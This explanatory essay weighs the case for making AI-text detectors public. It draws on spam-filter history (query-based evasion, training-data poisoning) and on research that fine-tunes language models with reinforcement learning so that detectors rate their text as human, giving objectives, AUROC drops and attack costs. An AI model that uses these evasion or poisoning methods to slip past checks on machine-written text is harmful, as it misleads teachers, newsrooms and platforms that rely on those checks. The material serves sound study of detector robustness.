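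Testing a detector on unpublished writing avoids the training-data problem. Whitcomb submitted two unreleased novels of about 35,000 words each, written years before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of the text. One writer's results are weak evidence about anyone else, but many people have old essays and stories on their computers. If enough of them ran the same check and reported every result, they could estimate the detector's false positive rate on text it wasn't trained on. They can do this only if ordinary people can query the detector.

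Another way to test a detector for bias is to run it on a flagged writer's earlier work. In 2026 Pangram flagged a Zimbabwean author's prize-winning story, which he says is entirely his own work. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, reports that Pangram classified two of his earlier stories, from 2018 and 2021, as fully human. This makes it less likely that his dialect or schooling caused the flag. But two stories are a small sample, Pangram may have trained on them, and a writer's style can change. The comparison also cannot establish how he wrote the disputed story.

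Other outside tests have been less favourable to detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that commercial detectors penalised acceptable AI-assisted editing of published abstracts and missed humanized text, though Jabarian and Imas found Pangram robust to humanizers. Wang and colleagues also asked a general-purpose model who had written each text. The model separated human from AI text better than four specialised detectors, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labelled 24 per cent of the human originals as AI.

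All these audits could work with query access alone, so they don't justify releasing a detector's weights. With open weights, though, a researcher can keep testing the same version after the company has replaced it, and a newsroom can check a confidential document without sending it to anyone.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case for openness also draws on cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on keeping its design secret, since the enemy might capture it. Later cryptographers generalised this into the principle that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Many people need to know a design, and replacing it is slow, whereas a key is short and easy to change. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find flaws before an enemy does. An attacker who knows how a modern cipher works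 may still face 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A trained detector has no key, so anyone who has its weights can calculate how it will score any text. Its owner could publish the design and keep the weights secret as if they were a key, but they would make a poor one because they come from training data and aren't random. Knowing a cipher's design doesn't help anyone guess its random key, whereas an attacker with data similar to the detector's can train a surrogate that makes many of the same judgements. The attacker doesn't need to recover the weights, because one text that passes is enough. A new random key restores a cipher's security at once after a leak, but a detector retrained on similar data may share many of the old one's weaknesses.

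A trained detector therefore probably cannot meet Kerckhoffs's standard, and publishing one that fails it will not make it secure. The principle still gives owners a good reason to measure how well a detector works against people who know it well, even if the owners plan to keep it secret. Watermarks with secret keys fit the principle better.

### Who gets to check

Restricting a detector also means deciding who deserves access. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) draws on a workshop with about 50 organisations from civil society, universities and industry. It describes a divide between the technology companies that build most detectors and the journalists, courts and civil society groups that need them. Large companies keep many of their tools private. Groups in the Global South are at a particular disadvantage, and marginalised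 people often lack both forensic training and contacts who could help. A small newsroom that receives a suspicious video just before an election may not know anyone with access to a strong detector.

People accused of using AI because of a detector's result need access to the detector too. A student facing a misconduct panel could run essays she wrote before chatbots existed through a public detector. If it flagged those as well, she would have good evidence that it wrongly flags her style. She could not do this with a detector open only to university staff. The Pan African Review article recommends that institutions give people transparent evidence and a real chance to respond, and that they examine drafts and document histories instead of relying on a score alone.

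Public access can also burden honest writers. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week, runs his work through Pangram before publishing and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check. If enough writers do the same, a detector with few false positives may still push people away from styles it tends to flag.

Stray and colleagues warn that wide access can itself be unfair, because the detectors that everyone can use may also be the easiest to evade. Poorer newsrooms would then have weaker detectors than the ones large companies keep for themselves. They propose that groups without access send suspicious items to trained allies who have it, and that support networks provide training and help decide whom to trust. Fewer people would then have access to a strong detector, and those who did could interpret its results. The arrangement would need enough staff to answer quickly, which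 matters to a newsroom just before an election. The accused student would still need an ally with access who was willing to test her old essays.

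## What happened to email spam filters under attack

Email spam filters have faced paid adversaries for decades, and spammers have been able to test messages against many of them. A spammer with an account at a large provider has query access to its filter, because they can send test messages to the account and see which ones arrive. Anyone can download an open-source filter such as SpamAssassin and test messages in private. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) estimated that spam had grown from about 10 per cent of email in 1998 to as much as 80 per cent, yet only a small fraction of it reached users. This is encouraging for public AI detectors only to the extent that the success came from classifying text rather than from other defences.

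### How a simple filter scores a message

Many early filters used naive Bayes, which measures how frequently each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail, then divides the first frequency by the second. If half of all mail is spam, multiplying these ratios for all the words in a message gives the odds that it is spam. In practice, filters add the logarithms of the ratios, so each word has a positive or negative score, and compare the total with a threshold. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, although words like "credit" and "card" tend to appear together.

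Here is an invented example.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Score (base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 2% | 10 | +1.0 |
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | +1.3 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| minutes | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | 0.25 | −0.6 |

A message with the words "free" and "pills" scores 2.3, which means the odds that it is spam are about 200 to 1. If the spammer adds the other three words and leaves the offer unchanged, the score falls to 0, or even odds.

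A linear filter adds up scores and applies a threshold to the total. Maximum entropy filters are also linear, but they set all the word scores jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

### A game with costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter loses a few points when it lets a spam through and 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many when it blocks a legitimate message. The spammer gains points when a spam gets through but loses some for every change to the message, because changes take up space or weaken the sales pitch. In most of the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for a delivered spam and lost one for each word added or replaced, so the spammer would change up to 20 words to get a message past the filter. If that wasn't enough, the spammer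 sent the message unchanged.

The filter is first trained on mail that nobody has tampered with. The spammer, who knows every word's score, then finds the easiest set of changes that gets each message past the filter. To account for these changes, a new filter takes each message that looks legitimate and adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that the spammer would have turned into exactly that message. It flags the message if the total is high enough.

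Dalvi and colleagues tested the new filter and an ordinary naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams. When the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

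The recovery is close to a best case, because the new filter was designed with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. A defence built only for adaptive attackers can also fail against careless ones. The new filter relies on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages whenever their costs allow it, so it treats an undisguised message as probably legitimate and would let through ordinary spam from someone who had never thought about filters.

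When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, it never settled. The words that the spammer added became common in spam, so retraining made the filter treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, the next retraining made them look innocent again, and the filter's results alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues also state a theorem, without printing the proof, that a stable outcome always exists in a simplified game where every change is either equally difficult or impossible. Finding that outcome requires knowing the probability of every possible message, which neither side knows.

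### What attackers can learn from verdicts

Real spammers rarely know a filter's word scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many test messages a spammer would need if they could see only whether each one got through. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then looks for the fewest changes that would get the spam through, which is easier than working out the whole filter.

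For a linear filter that checks which words are present, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always evade it with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries to the filter grows polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the number of words. If the attacker's list of changes is more than twice as long as the shortest possible list, some change in the shortest list must lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the attacker's list combined. Swapping it for those two shortens the list, and the attacker can repeat this until the list is at most twice the minimum length. The guarantee does not cover every kind of filter. For some filters built from arbitrary logical rules, finding the evasion with the fewest changes could take an exponential number of queries.

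They then attacked two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. Against naive Bayes, the typical attack took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words. With a shorter list of 1,000 common words, it took 25,000 queries and changed 34 words. A web page that allowed 100 checks a day would delay the first attack by seven years and the second by eight months, unless the attacker opened more accounts. But these queries produced a nearly optimal disguise for one message, and many attackers would accept a less optimal one that took fewer queries.

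A list of words that helps any message get through is more useful to a spammer. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, from the same year, measured how many of these "good words" a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam past each filter.

| Attacker's feedback | Words needed, naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed, maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
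| None | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Verdicts, using the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Verdicts, using the best words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The attacks without feedback used words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. The table overstates how well they worked, because it shows the best of four sources of ordinary English for each filter, and an attacker without feedback could not know which source to use. An attack using one of these sources needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them.

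The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent fewer spams than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it was much easier to beat when the attacker could send test messages and see which ones got through. It relied on a few words with very large scores, and such tests can find those words. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter would resist this kind of attack.

Whether the queries are worth making depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. They also considered giving attackers unreliable answers as a defence, but random errors would mostly force attackers to repeat their tests and would make the filter worse for everyone else.

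Retraining worked much better. Under attacks based on the filters' verdicts, the amount of spam caught fell by 63 to 87 per cent for naive Bayes and by almost 100 per cent for maximum entropy. After training on examples of the attack, both filters returned to within 1.5 per cent of their original performance. However, the simulated spammers kept using their old word lists against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

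An evasion that works on one filter may fail on another. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), took one short spam advertising a spyware remover and made thousands of versions with 10 to 400 extra words. They ran these through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both trained on messages from the same collection. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes classed 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate, and with 200 it passed them all. CRM114 caught every version at every length, and the common words made it rate the message as more likely to be spam. Wittel and Wu suspect that CRM114 was reacting to sequences of words as well as single words.

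The test used only one original message, so it provides little evidence about how often evasions transfer in general. It does illustrate a problem for spammers who want to reach many providers at once, though not for a student who has to get past one known detector.

### Corrupting the training data

Retraining gives attackers another way to defeat a filter, because they write some of the new training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) imagined a spammer who sends messages full of ordinary words. Recipients correctly mark the messages as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam. If it then blocks enough legitimate mail, users will turn it off and see the spammer's advertisements.

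SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1 per cent of its 10,000 training emails. The attack took more effort than that 1 per cent suggests, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the training emails, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an operator who checked for unusual length would probably have noticed them.

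A narrower attack is harder to spot. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends a client spam containing words a rival's bid is likely to use, so that the client's filter will block the bid. In tests on 20 target emails, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of a target's words changed how SpamBayes classified 60 per cent of the targets. *Misleading Learners*, a later book chapter on the same research, adds an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

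Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how each new message would change the filter's accuracy and discards the harmful ones. It caught every message from the broad attack without discarding any of 120 ordinary spams, but it failed against the narrow attack, whose damage appears only when the rival's bid arrives.

Spammers have tried to corrupt filters in practice, usually by training them to accept spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". He does not say how much damage they did. He recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, and testing each new version of a filter against a fixed set of known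 messages before using it. An AI detector that learned from corrections people entered on its public page would need the same precautions.

### What happened in the field

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, tested how well filters kept working over time against real spammers. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2.2 million spams collected between 1998 and 2010. SpamAssassin adds points for each suspicious feature in a message and normally marks the message as spam at five points. Its rules are public, so each release was roughly like publishing a detector's weights. The team switched off the rules that check sender blacklists because they could not reconstruct the old lists for every year.

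The new rules in each release worked best on spam from around the time of the release and became less effective afterwards, sometimes quickly. The only exception was the 2009 release, which spammers had had little time to study. The January 2007 release matched more features than any of the other five releases in over 65 per cent of spams from 2006, but in under 30 per cent of those from 2007. Part of that drop came from the comparison with the 2009 release, whose developers had already seen the spam of 2007.

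Old filters still caught some spam, however. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. Their figures for the groups, when combined, suggest that the 2002 release would catch about 30 per cent of the whole collection and the 2009 release about 87 per cent. The largest group was what the team calls "classical" spam, which probably named products like Viagra without disguise. The 2002 release caught 57 per cent of this group, and such messages still made up about a fifth of spam in 2010. The newer releases may also have flagged more legitimate mail, but the collection contains none to test this.

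The team compared how common individual features were before and after SpamAssassin began to look for them.

| Feature of the spam | Year the rule appeared | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
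| Sending computer identifies itself by a numerical address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Most of the features that disappeared were careless mistakes that a spammer could fix with one change to the software. The numerical address may have survived because it came from the sending computer, and spammers who rent hijacked home computers cannot easily change those computers' settings. But illegal characters became more common even though they would have been easy to remove. Some spammers may have used old software or not known that filters were looking for these characters.

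Keeping Hotmail's filter private gave it little protection because spammers could test messages on their own accounts. Goodman and colleagues report that some filtering techniques worked well on years of past spam, but spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail deploying them. In 2003, 5 per cent of spam sent to Hotmail hid words by writing letters as numerical codes. This trick is easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely use it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to zero. Breaking words up with invisible formatting, which had many variants and was harder to detect, grew from 7 to 15 per cent of spam over the same period.

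Microsoft's first filter faced much less evasion. Its developers trained it on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then left it without updates for many months. Words such as "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam throughout, because few people had filters and spammers had little reason to avoid those words. Spammers began to avoid them as filters spread. A little-used AI detector could also face little evasion at first, and its good results would then be weak evidence of how it would perform once many people had a reason to beat it.

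Some of the decline came from changes in the topics of spam rather than from evasion. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) tracked the words in one archive of spam through 2002 and found that many appeared in short bursts. "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged together one week as a money-transfer scam spread, and "christmas" surged at the end of the year. A filter trained in the spring would have missed some of the December spam even if no spammer had tested messages against the filter. The release of a new model has a similar effect on AI detectors.

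Spam does not seem to have become steadily harder to catch. Goodman and colleagues ran old and new filters on old and new email and found no material difference related to the age of the email. Yet a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on mail only a few weeks older. They suggest that spammers may rotate through techniques without getting better overall at evading filters, much as in the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. In that kind of contest, a filter can stay useful indefinitely if its owner keeps retraining it, but not if the owner publishes it and never updates it.

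### Spammers who did not try very hard

Filters may also have survived because most attacks on them were poor. Wittel and Wu observed in 2004 that spammers mostly disguised words or confused the software that splits a message into words, and rarely attacked the statistics behind the filter. Zdziarski, who developed filters himself, called adding random words or book excerpts "a glorious waste of time" in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008). He thought spammers had given up on attacking the statistics and were now trying to stop filters from reading the message, for example by putting the text in an image.

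In 2002, the programmer Jeremy Bowers predicted that statistical filters would eventually fail and leave people buried in unwanted mail. About four years later, in *The War On Spam*, he admitted he had been wrong. But he did not conclude that filters could withstand the best possible attack. He had never seen a spammer try the one he would have used, although a few had emailed him to try to find out what it was. He thought anyone clever enough to defeat the filters could find better-paid, legal work.

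Bowers's explanation, that the attackers were weak, is partly speculation and fits the early 2000s better than later years. By 2018 Bursztein was describing black-market services that tested malicious files against every major antivirus program, and spammer groups organised enough to file false reports on a massive scale. Gmail still remained usable, so weak attackers cannot be the whole explanation.

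His point about employment may work against AI detectors. A skilled programmer can work on beating them without becoming a criminal, since companies openly sell humanizers by subscription. The customers may be as careless as the average spammer, but the tools they buy can be written by more careful people.

### Why email stayed usable

Email providers had several advantages besides the text of the messages, including a constant supply of labels from recipients. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day whether a message they had received was spam, and its engineers could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. Recipients make mistakes, but they are generally the best judges of whether they wanted a message. Providers still depend on their reports. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, describes a new language model that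 reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before.

Providers also judge the sender. If a computer sends a lot of spam, they can block its address regardless of what its next message contains. Spammers responded by changing addresses often. Most blacklists were updated hourly, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address before the block took effect. Others rented hijacked computers, which one supplier offered for $3 a month each. Blocking addresses did not stop these spammers, but it made them keep paying for new ones.

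Sender reputation is of little use to a spam filter if spammers can impersonate trusted senders, and email by itself does not stop anyone from putting another person's address in the "from" line. Authentication lets the receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names. When one such system, SenderID, first appeared in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because they could register new domains and authenticate those. Authentication therefore cannot identify spam by itself, but it can prevent spammers from using another domain's good reputation, and a new domain has to earn its own.

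The large providers eventually made authentication compulsory for many senders. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced in October 2023 that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them. An earlier, looser requirement had already reduced unauthenticated mail to Gmail users by 75 per cent, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The new rules brought a further 65 per cent reduction, and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, according to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail has a commercial interest in authentication, and the figures count unauthenticated messages, many of which were not spam.

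Spammers also have to reach huge numbers of people, because few recipients buy anything, and sending millions of similar messages is itself suspicious. Providers compare incoming mail with known spam, so spammers have to vary every copy and still get each one past the filter. Proposals to make senders spend money or computing time on each message mostly failed because they would have worked only if nearly everyone had adopted them. But Goodman and colleagues report that charges and similar measures worked surprisingly well at stopping people from sending spam from free accounts such as Hotmail's.

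Finally, the provider controls whether and when a message arrives. Gmail holds back fewer than 0.05 per cent of messages for closer analysis, according to a Google white paper. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail slows down bulk mail that fails authentication and tells the sender why. The email company Leave Me Alone reports that since November 2025 Gmail has also rejected some of this mail permanently. A provider can be open about these rules because a spammer who reads them still has to prove control of a domain. The provider has more reason to hide what its classifiers do. Bursztein recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible, as late as possible, and never revealing a confidence value, whereas many public AI detectors show a percentage within seconds.

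A filter's mistakes usually do little damage. The recipient can still find a legitimate message in the spam folder, although Fawcett notes that losing a single important message this way can make people doubt the filter.

Gmail's filter combines a reputation system, a simple linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques that Bursztein did not disclose. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* (current in August 2026) states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At those rates, Gmail blocks about 14 billion spam emails a day, and up to 14 million a day could still get through.

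The 99.9 per cent figure needs some caution because it covers all of Gmail's defences together, so it doesn't measure how well a text classifier would do alone. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported nearly the same figure years earlier, when Google put spam at 50 to 70 per cent of the mail Gmail received. In 2024 Google also announced that its new language model blocked 20 per cent more spam than before. That would be impossible if the filter had already been catching 99.9 per cent of the same spam, so the two figures must count different things. Even the combined defences sometimes fail. On 24 January 2026 Gmail's spam checks worked poorly for nearly five hours, according to Leave Me Alone's summary of Google's incident report.

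### How far the comparison goes

A spammer has to ask the recipient for something. The spammer can disguise a link or the name of a product, but removing it defeats the purpose of the message. This limits how far spammers can change a message to get past a filter, and it is why Dalvi and colleagues counted every change against the spammer. An AI-written essay has no telltale content that the student must keep. The student needs a sound argument and good grammar, which human essays have too, and can change any of the word choices that triggered the detector.

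A spam filter can also work without determining whether a person or an AI wrote a message. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, which found that AI generated about half of the spam in its data. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, does not find this worrying as long as the spam remains text. A provider can still block an AI-written message because of its sender or link, however well written it is.

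The study also shows how hard it is to get labels for AI detection. According to KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*, the researchers assumed that people wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure their detector's false positive rate. They can't assume the same of later emails, so a change in how human spammers write could account for some of the apparent rise in AI spam.

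Recipients cannot fill this gap, because someone reading an essay or a product review usually doesn't know whether an AI wrote it. A developer can make its own AI samples, but it won't receive 100,000 fairly reliable verdicts a day on what evaders are submitting. AI detectors can therefore only partly copy the retraining that kept spam filters working.

The other advantages depend on who is using the detector. A social media platform resembles an email provider because it can see an account's history, notice a thousand similar posts and delay or limit their spread. A teacher with one essay, or a newsroom with one anonymous video, has little evidence besides the content. The table compares the two cases with email.

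| What helped email providers | Does a platform checking posts have it? | Does a teacher or newsroom checking one item have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many reliable labels from users | Mostly no. Users can report unwanted posts but rarely know whether AI made them. | No |
| Sender reputation | Yes, for established accounts. New accounts have no record. | Partly. A teacher may know a student's earlier work, but an anonymous source has no record. |
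| Authentication of origin | Partly. Signed records exist for some media files, but pasted text carries none. | Partly. A missing record proves little. |
| Attackers need volume | Yes for spam and bot networks, no for a single forged video | No. One success is enough. |
| Control of delivery | Yes | Partly. A newsroom can delay publication, and a school can ask for drafts, but neither controls where else the item appears. |
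| Mistakes are easy to undo | Often, if the platform only limits a post's reach | Rarely for an accused student. A newsroom can keep checking. |
| Most attackers are unskilled | Uncertain, since anyone can buy a humanizer | Uncertain, for the same reason |

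## How far detection falls when writers optimise against it

A spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments used thousands of test messages to learn which words to add to spam. Someone with a language model can use a similar number of detector queries to train the model. Without further queries, everything the model writes afterwards will be harder to detect.

In laboratory tests, attackers with full access to a detector (a copy of its weights, or as many scores as they want) have usually reduced its performance to near chance or below, often in less than a day. A detector based on writing style held up much better until the researchers who had defended it built their own attack.

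### Turning a score into a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes something, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring writing more likely. AI companies often base the score on what people find helpful. An attacker can instead base it on a detector, and reward the model whenever the detector rates its text as human-written.

A model trained for that reward alone would drift towards any string of words that the detector happens to misjudge, including nonsense. The attacker therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, gave the first clear demonstration of this attack. Their objective was:

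maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's response, and *r* is how human the detector rates that response. E is the average over many prompts and responses. *π* is the model in training, and *π*₀ is the fixed original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models write. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under *π* to its probability under *π*₀, averaged over many texts written by *π*. The divergence is 0 if the models are identical, and about 0.69 if every text *π* writes is twice as likely under *π* as under *π*₀.

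The number *β* sets how heavily the model is penalised for drifting from the original model. Suppose a change in style would raise the average reward by 0.3 and the divergence by 2. The gain in reward outweighs the penalty only if *β* is below 0.15. A high *β* keeps the text fluent, because the original model was fluent, but it also preserves the patterns that made the original detectable. The penalty does not measure whether the text is accurate or still answers the prompt.

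Nicks and colleagues had the model write two continuations of the same opening, checked which one the detector rated as more human, and trained the model to prefer that one. Training directly on the scores, which pursues the same objective, gave much worse results. The preference method needs only the detector's scores, so for this kind of attack, the main benefit of having its weights is free and private queries.

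### How much text detectors lost

Nicks and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to evade detectors when continuing the openings of web pages for about 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. Their main target was a classifier that OpenAI published in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. Less than a day of fine-tuning cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63. It also raised the model's perplexity on human-written web text from 8.7 to 9.0, which means the model became slightly worse at predicting such text. When the researchers accepted a larger loss of fluency, AUROC fell to 0.30, so the detector usually rated the AI text as more human than the human text.

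They repeated the attack on other detectors, with three runs for each. For each detector, the table gives the run that best evaded detection among those that raised perplexity by no more than 1.

| Detector used as the reward | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI classifier, large | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI classifier, small | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.61 |
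| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Originality (commercial) | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Winston (commercial) | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Sapling (commercial) | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Sapling's performance barely changed, and Winston's was already close to chance before the attack. The paper's figures for a fourth commercial detector, GPTZero, conflict. In one set its AUROC stays at 0.57, and in another it is 0.16 after a similar run. Originality is the most worrying case because it was almost perfect on this text at the start.

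Another test of Originality was closer to a classroom setting. Fine-tuning a small chat model on creative writing for two hours lowered Originality's AUROC on the model's stories from 0.94 to 0.85. The true positive rate, at 1 per cent false positives, fell much further, from 89 to 32 per cent, and then to 23 per cent after a second round of training. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are AI-made, the share of correct flags would drop from 91 to 72 per cent if everyone used the twice-tuned model. The detector would also miss more than three-quarters of the AI text.

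The attack was cheap. About 10,000 scores were enough to meaningfully lower the OpenAI classifier's accuracy, and that many queries to a commercial detector typically cost less than $150. Data and training together cost a few hundred dollars. On a public page that allowed 100 checks a day, 10,000 queries from one account would take 100 days. The attacker also doesn't have to retrain for each kind of writing. Training on general chatbot answers lowered the OpenAI classifier's AUROC on essays from 0.83 to 0.43, compared with 0.26 after training on essays themselves.

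The quality of the tuned model's text depended on the strength of the penalty. With a moderate penalty, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's text to the original's slightly more than half the time, while human judges slightly preferred the original's. With a weak penalty, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's text in only 41 per cent of comparisons. In one run where the penalty was too weak, an abstract that began with neuroimaging evidence went on to discuss British Army battalions in Singapore.

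Nicks and colleagues concluded that people should stop using AI-text detectors, including closed commercial ones. They suspect that robust detection may be impossible in practice, since attackers can use any new detector as a training reward. The experiments support this advice where a single clean result matters, or where most people have a strong reason to evade detection. They are weaker evidence about screening, because the detectors stayed fixed while the attacker trained and every AI text in the final tests came from an optimised model.

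### The style that survived

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) asked whether this kind of training removes a model's writing style or only the statistical traces that common detectors use. Their detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers. The network was trained on human writing to give similar numbers to texts by the same person, whatever the topic. StyleDetect measures how close a new text's numbers are to those of 100 examples of AI writing.

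They fine-tuned three open models as Nicks and colleagues had, using Fast-DetectGPT as the reward, and tested them on Reddit comments. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.66 to 0.34 for Binoculars, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for StyleDetect. StyleDetect still scored 0.96 when the team used it as the reward. Another detector, which had the same 100 examples but compared meaning instead of style, never scored above 0.67, so the examples alone don't explain StyleDetect's success.

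The examples did help, but they came from the model under test, before its fine-tuning, and a teacher rarely knows which model a student used. Examples from a different model worked almost as well in a separate test, but that test appears to have used ordinary AI text, not text optimised to evade detection.

StyleDetect's numbers have no labels, so its results don't show which habits survived. Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, measured named features. They trained a Llama model to prefer human-written news articles to its own versions, without using any detector's scores. This cut RADAR's true positive rate from 93 to 62 per cent, at 1 per cent false positives. Yet across a large set of grammatical and vocabulary features, the model's articles stayed as easy to separate from human ones as before. On a scale from 0 (no difference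 between the groups) to 1 (complete separation), separation was 0.763 before training and 0.764 after. The model's use of names and its variety of words over short stretches became more human, while its punctuation and proportion of content words became less so.

Rivera Soto and colleagues think generic evasion leaves style intact because there is no single human style to move towards. Training a model to sound less like a machine doesn't teach it to sound like any particular person. The direct attack on StyleDetect may also have failed for a simpler reason. If both of a model's candidate comments are in its usual style, choosing the better one provides little information about how to change that style.

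The researchers then attacked their own defence with a rewriting model that imitates a particular human author from a few samples. They trained it further to fool a classifier designed to spot the model's own output, which took a little over a day on eight high-end graphics processors. The rewrites evaded all nine detectors in the study, including three that used writing style, when the detectors were given one document at a time.

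The rewrites also preserved less meaning than ordinary paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.93 on a computed measure of shared meaning. They reproduced the writing habits of the people they imitated, too. One tidy blender review came back with a run of exclamation marks and the spelling "consistancy", a style better suited to Reddit than to a term paper.

Detection recovered when the detectors could pool several documents by the same writer. For text from models trained with a detector's scores, as in Nicks and colleagues' attack, five Reddit comments averaging 58 tokens each were enough for reliable detection. The imitation attack took more documents to detect. On blog posts from newer models, the best detector's AUROC, measured only at false positive rates up to 1 per cent, fell from 0.91 to 0.59 when it was given one rewritten post. It recovered to 0.87 with five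 posts, 0.98 with ten and 1.00 with 25. With ten documents, the best detector reached only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews.

On essays, detectors identified the output of one version of the rewriter perfectly from three paragraphs. Against a stronger version, the best detector scored only 0.74, even with five paragraphs.

Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that schools keep students' earlier essays and platforms keep posting histories, so a defender often has several texts from the same writer. But pooling those texts works best when AI wrote most of them. If a student uses a chatbot for one essay in ten, the other nine weaken the pooled evidence of AI use.

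The first version of *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style* (2025) ended by backing earlier advice not to rely on detection. The revised version, published at a conference in 2026, recommends judging a writer by several documents. The core findings are much the same in both, so the team seems to have changed its mind about what they mean. The later advice fits the findings better, at least for platforms, but it is little help to a teacher who has one suspicious essay from a new student.

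### Evasion with a limit on lost meaning

The penalty in Nicks and colleagues' objective preserves a model's general behaviour, but an attacker disguising an existing text also needs to preserve its meaning. Wang, Shen and colleagues (June 2026) made this a condition of training in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their model's rewrites had to average at least 0.85 for similarity to the source texts on BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word in context and gives 1 for identical texts. Training gave more weight to similarity whenever the average fell below 0.85, and shifted weight back towards evasion when it rose above.

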